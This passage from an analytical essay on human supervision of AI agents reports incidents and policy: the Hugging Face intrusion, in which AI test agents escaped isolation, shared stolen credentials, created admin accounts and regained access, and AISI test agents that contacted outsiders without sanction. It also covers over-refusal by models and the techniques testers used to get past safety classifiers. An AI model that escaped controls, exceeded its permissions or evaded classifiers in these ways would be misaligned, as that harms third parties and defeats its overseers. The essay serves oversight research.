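Computer code lies somewhere in between. A test runs in seconds, and the one that exposed the missing refunds needed only two entries, but someone has to think of the test. Relins and Birks cite an experiment in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time on repairs, but the difference suggests that good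 checking uses up a fair amount of the time the agent saves.

The argument is strongest for a summary of 10,000 documents. At five minutes a document, a person would need about 830 hours to read them all, or roughly 21 working weeks. If the summary makes 100 claims and gives a source for each, a reviewer can check all 100 in about eight hours, 1% of the reading time. This would catch invented facts and misquotations, but not omissions. Random sampling has the same weakness here as in later review. If the reviewer spends another 25 hours reading 300 of the documents, they have only a 3% chance of reading any particular one, such as a witness statement that clears a suspect.

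The fourth step also has a gap, because a reviewer can know the right answer without having written it down. A police officer who interviewed a witness can spot mistakes in a tool's draft report of the interview in a few minutes, and the tool has still saved them the typing. The argument is much stronger when the reviewer has no first-hand knowledge, as with a supervisor who reads only the summary.

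Relins and Birks therefore show that human checking involves a trade-off between effort and missed errors, more than that it is incoherent. Quick checks catch some kinds of error, and an organisation can accept the rest if the consequences are minor. Accepting those errors is difficult to defend where one omission could put the wrong person in prison. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have enough evidence about how the models behave in police work.

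The trade-off matters less for the analyst in the opening case. Her supervisor does not need to work out again which people belong to the same circles, since the accuracy of the answer is not his concern. He needs to know whose records they are and whether the agency may search them in this way. That could take a single phone call, provided that he recognises the question as worth asking. (A security clearance does not guarantee that he will.)

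### Ways to make checking better

Supervisors can improve, and showing them their mistakes may be the most promising method. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a supervisor misses them, the organisation can give that supervisor a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this remedy or the others they propose, but Dissanayake and colleagues tested something similar. Halfway through their study, they showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. The study had no comparison group that went without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

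The benefit may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it is real, an organisation would have to plant errors very often to keep people alert, and these harmless fakes would take up much of their time. Planted errors would still be valuable for measuring how well supervisors catch defects, because supervisors' confidence is a poor guide. Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, and their confidence barely changed after the feedback. Gaze and heart-rate measurements also did not reliably distinguish the tasks where people caught the defect, so an attention monitor like Uber's could not replace planted errors.

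Rotation and enforced breaks address tiredness and boredom. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, if every approver stopped well before their fiftieth request and came back fully rested, the catch rate might stay near 17% instead of falling to 5%. Approvers would still let through about five dangerous commands in six. Breaks would probably not have helped in Tempe, where the operator was rested and her phone was streaming from the start of the trip.

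Training on known-wrong cases should help most when people do not know what an error looks like. The higher success rate of advanced programmers and the improvement after feedback both fit this. But Uber's training programme had covered almost exactly the situation that the operator later faced, using dummies as jaywalkers. She was not looking at the road, so her failure was not one of judgement. After the crash, Uber added training on distraction, but it also changed the number of people in the car and how it monitored them.

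Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents anchoring and lets others compare the first judgement with the final decision. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A larger problem, which Relins and Birks describe, is that judging the whole task independently takes as long as doing it. A hospital could still do this for a sample of cases, for example by having a senior radiologist read one scan in twenty before seeing the software's result.

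The equivalent for an agent is to decide in advance what it may do. The standing rules in Yan's experiment were an attempt at this, but they failed, mainly because participants kept choosing "ask". "Never" rules would have blocked the actions they covered, but people seem reluctant to commit before they know the details.

Organisations can also ask people for fewer and larger judgements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all of its changes together. This might hold users' attention better. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The agent may not follow its plan, however. Mitchell and colleagues report that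 experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, so someone still has to compare the actions with the plan.

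## Whether a supervisor can stop harm in time

A supervisor who notices a problem and judges it correctly can still be too late. It takes time to notice the activity, time to decide what to do about it, and time for the halt to take effect. Together, these delays must be shorter than the time until the harm is final, meaning that nobody can undo it:

$$t_{notice} + t_{decide} + t_{halt} < t_{final}$$

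Time is measured from the start of the harmful activity. In the earlier formula for the share of harm that a supervisor prevents, $p_{time}$ is the share of cases in which this inequality holds. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar idea to much larger dangers, asking whether people and institutions can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work.

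How often a supervisor looks affects the first delay. Suppose she checks a dashboard once every $R$ minutes, and that deciding and halting together take $a$ minutes. If a harmful act is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, her chance of stopping it in time is

$$\frac{t_{final} - a}{R}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If the harm becomes final after 20 minutes and $a$ is 5 minutes, hourly checks give her a 25% chance, and checks every 15 minutes are always enough. But if deciding and halting take 20 minutes, she will be too late however often she looks.

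### How long harm takes to become final

Suppose a fairly quick supervisor takes five minutes to notice a problem, five to decide and two to halt the system, for a total of 12 minutes. The times in the table are also assumptions.

| Activity | Time until the harm is final | Are 12 minutes fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report that someone will send tomorrow | About a day | Yes |
| Making a payment that goes through at once | 10 seconds | No |
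| Making a payment that the bank holds for four hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | 1 second | No |
| Deleting a database with a backup that lasts 30 days | 30 days | Yes, except for data newer than the backup |
| Breaking into a network | Minutes for the first stolen file, hours or days for the rest | Only for part of the harm |

How long supervisors have to stop a harmful payment or deletion depends on how soon it becomes final. Delaying that point is often cheaper for an organisation than making its supervisors faster, but the delay only protects against an agent that can't remove it. For example, if an agent that can delete a database can also delete its backup, a 30-day period for restoring the data shrinks to about a second.

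A draft is easy to supervise only until someone sends it. After that, the author can still correct a wrong figure, but if the draft named a confidential witness, its readers already know the name.

An intrusion differs from the other examples because the harm comes from many separate actions. A supervisor who steps in after the first theft can still prevent later ones. If the intruder takes $r$ harmful actions a minute, a supervisor with a total delay of $L$ minutes stops it after about $r \times L$ of them.

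### Choosing between watching and approval

Live supervision is enough when the supervisor's total delay is reliably shorter than $t_{final}$. If the delay is much shorter, later review may be enough too. For example, a company that keeps protected backups for 30 days could review deletions once a week and still restore anything important.

Prior approval is necessary when harm would become irreversible before a supervisor could react. For example, an approver can spend an hour reviewing a payment that would become irreversible ten seconds after it was sent, provided that the payment can wait that long and there are enough approvers.

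Neither form of supervision is practical when harm quickly becomes irreversible and the action cannot wait. In the Tempe crash, the few seconds between detection and impact were too short for anyone to approve braking. Approval also becomes impractical when thousands of agents take irreversible actions every minute. In such cases, an organisation has to rely on technical controls, make the actions reversible, or not give the system the task.

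The analyst's request in the opening case should require prior approval, because the system might answer it in a few minutes and the agency cannot then unlearn who belongs to which circle. This kind of analysis can probably wait a day, and an agency is unlikely to buy large sets of personal records often. A person could therefore approve each purchased dataset before anyone searches it. This would take few decisions and leave time to find out whose records they are.

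### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to keep them off the internet. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

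According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Within 26 minutes, they had shared working credentials with one another. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they expanded from one part of the system to administrative control of several groups of servers.

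Hugging Face's staff ended the attack on Monday, July 13, by cutting off the agents' access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first theft. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, a week after it ended. Its staff had asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

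People did stop harm in this case, with a lot of help from software. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI-assisted detection with first flagging the intrusion. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody had combined them or raised their priority during the attack. The halt came too late to keep the agents from copying four private code repositories. It also may not fully explain the decline in activity, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended together around the start of July 12, for unknown reasons.

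The agents worked too quickly for anyone to follow step by step. On July 11 alone, investigators recorded 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. At that rate, even the quick supervisor, with a 12-minute delay, would have let through about 64 more actions after the attack began.

OpenAI's staff had much more time than this, because the warning signs began weeks earlier. On-call staff answered alerts, but the company does not seem to have assigned anyone to watch these runs live. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, an alert led responders to the evaluation. They found agents using an internal software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

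On July 5, after that service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the credentials and fixed the weakness. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

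Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. So on June 27 the inequality would have held with two weeks to spare, and the failure was mainly of judgement. By July 11 the first theft was minutes from spreading, and it was probably too late for a person to contain it.

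Requiring approval for each of the agents' actions would have been difficult. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some had already found ways around the controls meant to block internet access. They might have got around an approval step too, since it works only if software holds the action until someone answers. Requiring approval for the July 7 restart would have been more practical. Under a rule that evaluations stay off until someone can explain what the agents had been doing, a person would have had one decision to make and as long as necessary to make it.

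### From alert to halt

OpenAI's response on July 19 shows the delay after an alert more clearly. At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including keys and credentials, at 14:43, and an agent had created a new administrator account at 16:48.

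Under rules that OpenAI introduced afterwards, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Following these rules on July 19 would have meant a pause by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. But only 26 minutes passed between the first theft from Hugging Face and the sharing of credentials, so a pause an hour after that theft would have come too late to prevent the sharing. The new rules help against attacks like that only if an earlier warning sign triggers the alert.

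June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, and the intrusion at Hugging Face also spread over a weekend. This could be a coincidence, but agents can keep running when offices are closed. If a team responds within ten minutes on weekdays but takes ten hours on a Sunday, its good average doesn't protect people whose data an agent steals on a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

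Investigating an incident also takes far longer than a supervisor can wait before halting the system. According to METR, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to work out what the agents had done. They still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours with AI help, after commercial models had refused to analyse the attack records because the records looked like an attack. In both cases, a supervisor who waited to understand everything before acting would have been too late to stop any of the harm.

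### Two cases where noticing took longer

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later in July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on several models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), all 19 came from a few connected behaviours, so they should not count as 19 independent failures.

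The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, according to the Institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Scientific American reports that the Institute noticed it when general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. This suggests that nobody was assigned to follow each run. The messages to outsiders would have been an obvious warning to anyone doing so. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so most of the delay probably came before the discovery, and a faster way to stop the system would have saved about an hour at most.

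One agent tried to get harmful code into an outside software project, but the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it. The maintainer was not there to supervise an AI system, but the project already had a form of prior approval, because the code could wait indefinitely and do nothing in the project until a person accepted it. This is good evidence that approval can stop a harmful act, though one refusal does not show how many other maintainers would have done the same.

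Other actions, such as sending deceptive emails, did not require anyone's consent. The Institute could have required a person's approval before an agent contacted anyone outside the test. Legitimate requests should have been rare, so approvers would have had time to read them carefully. But software would have had to recognise each attempted contact and hold it for approval. The Institute later worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It found no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

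The delay was much longer in another case, in which OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. By then, a supervisor could limit the consequences but not prevent the access. A person supervising live would have had to notice it on the day it happened. Software that required a person's consent before agents entered any government system could have prevented it.

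### What a halt requires

A supervisor needs a stop control that works on everything the system is running. This is easy with one car but harder with thousands of agents. OpenAI began stopping the hacking evaluations on July 19 and had fully blocked new ones by July 20. It reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut that down on July 29. The company is building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. On a customer's classified network, a developer may have no way to shut the system down remotely.

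Stopping the agents also does not undo what they have set up. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different model had found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. A complete halt therefore includes cancelling credentials and removing leftover access, and $t_{halt}$ should include the time both take. The stop control must also be out of the agents' reach, since an agent with administrator rights might be able to disable it.

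The system also needs a safe state to stop in. A driverless truck can pull off the road, but stopping in a fast lane could cause the crash the supervisor wanted to prevent. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records might leave some in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. Developers can divide such a task into stages and keep the old copy until the last stage is complete, so that a supervisor can halt it between stages without losing records. OpenAI's evaluations already had a fairly safe state, because pausing a test mostly delays research, and this makes the advice on June 27 harder to defend.

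Finally, people have to be able to afford false alarms. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $H$ the harm that a halt would prevent, and $C$ the cost of halting for nothing. Halting is worthwhile on average when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected cost of a needless halt, $qH > (1-q)C$, which gives

$$q > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If a needless pause costs $10,000 and a real incident would cost $5 million, the threshold for halting is about 0.2%, so the supervisor should halt even if roughly 499 out of 500 such alarms are false. Few people would be comfortable doing this, particularly if colleagues complain after each interruption. OpenAI's new rule makes halting easier by requiring a pause unless staff can show that the alarm is false.

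The disruption from false alarms depends on how many there are and how much each one stops. Fifty false alarms a week that each pause one experiment for two hours take away 100 hours of running time. That is trivial across thousands of experiments, but for a single system that runs around the clock it is about 60% of the week, and the system's owners would probably start ignoring the alarms or turn them off. Stopping only part of a system's work can keep the disruption tolerable. For example, a supervisor could freeze an agent's payments while it continues drafting reports, and would then have less reason to wait for certainty before acting.

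## Who the supervisor answers to

A supervisor may see a forbidden use, understand it and have time to stop it, but still let it go ahead because she lacks authority or independence.

Authority is a recognised right to intervene, so other people have to comply when the supervisor refuses an action or halts a system. Independence means the people whose activity she supervises cannot reward or punish her for her decisions.

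A supervisor can have either authority or independence without the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises some Boeing employees to approve aircraft designs on its behalf, but Boeing pays their salaries. The NTSB did not answer to Uber when it investigated the Tempe crash, but it can only recommend changes.

### The personal cost of stopping a system

For an organisation, halting a system is worthwhile when the probability $q$ that an alarm is real exceeds $C/(C+H)$, which came to about 0.2% in the earlier example. The supervisor's own interests can give a very different answer. Suppose that a needless halt costs her $s$, perhaps through a worse appraisal. If she lets real harm happen, someone traces it to her with probability $r$, and she then pays $b$. Considering only herself, she halts when $qrb > (1-q)s$, which gives

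$$q > \frac{s}{s + rb}$$

If $s$ and $b$ are equal and $r$ is one in ten, she needs to be about 91% sure before she acts. She would therefore ignore almost every alarm her organisation should want her to act on.

This also assumes that she loses nothing if the alarm was real. That is plausible for a malfunction, but not if her own superior ordered the forbidden use. She then loses $s$ even when she is right, so she halts only when $qrb > s$, and with these numbers no probability is high enough to make her halt. Some people follow their conscience and report wrongdoing even when it harms them greatly, but a safeguard that depends on unusual courage will often fail.

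Organisations can reduce $s$. OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default does this, because a person who pauses an agent is only following instructions. The rule reduces $s$ less if the person complaining about the pause can also change the rule.

### Human judgement under Directive 3000.09

The customer's staff usually have the most authority over a deployed system and the least independence from the people using it. For US weapons, the main rule about their role is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

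The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. What the operator does depends on the kind of weapon.

| Kind of weapon | Operator's part | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets or specific groups of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and end an attack that the weapon began | Yes, except for certain defences against incoming attacks |
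| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The first row is close to prior approval, and the second is close to live watching. In a senior review, three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. They check, among other things, that operators can understand the controls and know how to switch functions off. This is a serious check on the design, but the officials are not there when someone uses the weapon. Lawfare points out that the directive does not ban any particular type of weapon, although many people believe it does.

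The directive never defines "appropriate". The Arms Control Association criticised the 2023 revision for leaving the phrase unexplained again, and CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, noted that the wording had not changed. Some vagueness may be justified, because a ship's crew with seconds to shoot down a missile cannot deliberate as long as people planning a strike can. Sterz and colleagues left "sufficient" undefined for much the same reason. But without a definition, an operator who thinks her unit gives her too little time to judge has no standard to cite when she objects to her commander.

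The department can write more definite rules when it wants to, including one for software development that is clear enough for a programmer to tell whether someone has followed it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to security or safety.

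Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the analyst's search through purchased records. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not bind the CIA. Software that recommends targets is a harder case. If an operator selects each target from an AI-generated list, her weapon still counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, however little she questioned the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

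### Who can change the rules

The directive is the department's own policy. The deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 version and can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Neither the approval nor a waiver requires a vote in Congress.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but it is unclear whether a new version is in force. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty rewrite could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Yearly review is a reasonable response to fast-changing technology, but it also gives people who want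 fewer restrictions a regular chance to remove them.

In April 2026, without announcing it, the department revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that expects a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then watch actions as they happen instead of approving them beforehand. The chapter describes a possible future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how much authority it leaves to operators.

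Civilian agencies can loosen their own limits too. The Department of Homeland Security now allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. If a supervisor objects to a use because the directive prohibits it, the officer could waive that prohibition.

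Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders but obey lawful ones, and a developer's red line is not a law. A military supervisor who stops a lawful use because it crosses a red line may be disobeying an order, unless the contract or a military rule also forbids that use. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on without federal approval. The authority to stop a use therefore rests mostly with the people responsible for completing the mission.

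### The Pentagon's capacity to test and monitor

Operators and commanders who raise concerns about a system are harder to overrule if they can cite independent test results. A report showing that a targeting system misidentifies two vehicles in five, for example, is harder to dismiss than someone's statement that it seems unreliable.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to provide such evidence. Under Directive 3000.09, it evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions, and it sets standards for collecting data after they enter use. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to carry out the change, and that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes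 from its oversight list. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, still well below its earlier level. In his memo, Hegseth predicted that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the military more efficient.

A second unit, the Responsible AI Division, helps teams follow the department's AI guidelines. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the positions by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. More than 300 AI projects are under way, which is over 100 for each of the three people hired.

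The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of those projects, which included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know whether the system would be monitored.

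There are also gaps in the evidence on how well these systems work. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Maven may have improved a lot since 2024, but Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has no independent measurements to show whether it has. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August 2026 the department had missed its deadlines for setting up all three.

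In a January speech that KJZZ quotes, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". This could justify accepting more failures in some programmes, but it is a weaker reason not to measure them, since commanders need to know how often a fast system is wrong to decide when to use it. Kane and Chaudhry, who favour faster adoption, think testing would speed it up because operators bypass tools they do not trust. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify who oversees AI and to address the staff shortage, but it had not carried them out by October 22.

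The independence of the testers matters as well as their number. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies whose products it evaluates. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, question whether the department can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. A Senate committee has proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would probably understand the weapons well and could test them sooner, but they would also answer to a commander who wants the weapons in use.

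### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act goes into much more detail about supervision. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button.

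These requirements cover much of the first three conditions. Authority comes mainly from Article 26, which requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires these people to be independent of the deployer. For example, a personnel manager could have full authority to overrule a hiring system and still fear the director who bought it.

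A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces from a street camera. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%, but the rate stays at 20% if the second person copies the first. Even if they check separately, the two may share an employer, a deadline and a blurred photograph, any of which could lead them to the same mistake. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and such software is especially likely to be used in these areas.

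A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, Article 14 is mainly a guide to what providers and deployers should prepare for.

The Act would not help with the analyst's request even if her agency were European. It excludes systems that an organisation, public or private, places on the market or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act would cover a police force using the same model to investigate ordinary crimes. Other laws still apply to intelligence agencies, but the exclusion removes the Act's requirement for a trained person with authority to stop the system.

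### Inspectors who work on the premises

Outside inspectors usually arrive late and know little about the place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to avoid this by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They work there every day and can watch repairs, read records and question staff.

NRC regulations require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and immediate access comparable to that of regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. This makes even occasional checks more of a deterrent, because staff cannot prepare for them.

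An inspector can raise a problem with the plant's managers and report it to the NRC, which can issue fines or order a shutdown. She does not operate the plant and cannot switch off a reactor herself. Relying on others to act could be too slow to stop an AI agent that steals credentials in minutes. It is better suited to stopping a forbidden use that continues for weeks, because the inspector does not have to persuade the plant's owner on her own.

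Plant owners pay for most of this through fees to the NRC, but they do not choose the inspectors or decide their careers. An inspector can therefore be independent of a company that helps fund the inspections, but only if the company has no say over what happens to that inspector.

Inspectors who work beside the same engineers for years may come to like them and see things their way, and so accept explanations that a stranger would question. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing policy limits an inspector's time at one site to seven years. But each new inspector has to learn the plant. If that takes a year, it uses about 14% of a seven-year stay and 50% of a two-year one. Knowledge of an AI developer's systems probably goes out of date faster than knowledge of a nuclear plant, so less useful knowledge would be lost by moving inspectors sooner.

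Rotating resident inspectors between plants also does nothing about sympathy for the owner among their superiors. In 2001, NRC staff prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks. The agency instead agreed to let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining over part of it. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce the financial impact on the owner. The agency had authority and was legally independent, but it had come to weigh the owner's costs too heavily against safety.

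### Embedded evaluators at AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This arrangement shares the most useful feature of resident inspection, continuous presence. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack came only after it was over. An evaluator already working at OpenAI on June 27 might have questioned the advice to leave the test running.

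However, the evaluators have access only because a company promised it, while the NRC's inspectors have it by law. The evaluators' authority and independence will depend on who selects them, who can dismiss them, whether they can publish without permission and whether anyone must act on their warnings. A company that can end the arrangement has some power over them even if it never threatens to. METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so invited outsiders can be candid, but it is harder to know whether they would remain so after relying on the same company for access for several years.

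It is also unclear whether either company has evaluators in place yet. Amodei presented the commitment as part of a plan to control the pace of frontier AI development, so the evaluators would most likely work in the laboratories. There they could examine how a model behaves and test the safety stack before a customer receives the model. They would not see what the analyst asks the model to do on her agency's network without the agency's permission or a legal right of entry, and NSPM-11 provides for neither.

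## How supervision compares with technical controls

Technical controls avoid several problems that make people unreliable supervisors. They can check every request within seconds, and they aren't affected by fatigue or threats of dismissal. But each kind of control has its own weaknesses.

### Trained refusals

Developers train a model to refuse forbidden requests by giving it many examples of them and rewarding it for declining. They also include harmless requests that it should answer. The refusal is then part of the model and needs no extra software. Because the model learned from examples, though, a forbidden request with unusual wording can still get an answer. A prompt that reliably gets around a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

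In tests with single forbidden requests in August 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Newer models do not always do better. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of its system card.

A failure rate of 1.24% is low for one request, but a user can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.24% chance of success, the user would need 56 attempts for an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would probably need fewer.

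Training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse legitimate work. In cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. An engineer testing her own company's defences sends requests that look much like an attacker's.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a second barrier outside the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company builds one. Staff list prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses, generate artificial conversations of each type, and train a separate model on them. When Anthropic first deployed these classifiers on Claude Opus 4, they covered only biological weapons, so they would not have blocked the analyst's search through purchased records.

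*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how testers got past an earlier version of the classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately. Some testers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in metaphors or code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. The newer version therefore checks each answer together with its prompt as the model writes it.

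To keep this affordable, the first check on every exchange reuses calculations that the protected model already performs, so it adds very little computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

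Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found one high-risk weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to an attacker. When researchers tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

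These results are impressive, although the researchers work for Anthropic. The tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where problems are usually recognisable from the text alone. Even in this field, it can matter who is asking. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking their legitimacy, security and record of compliance, and continues to monitor what they do. A person therefore makes one decision about each customer rather than judging every request.

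### Restricted permissions and isolation

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. An agent without access to the payment system can't send money, even if a prompt has led it to try. Isolation, often in a closed environment called a sandbox, blocks access to everything outside the agent's workspace.

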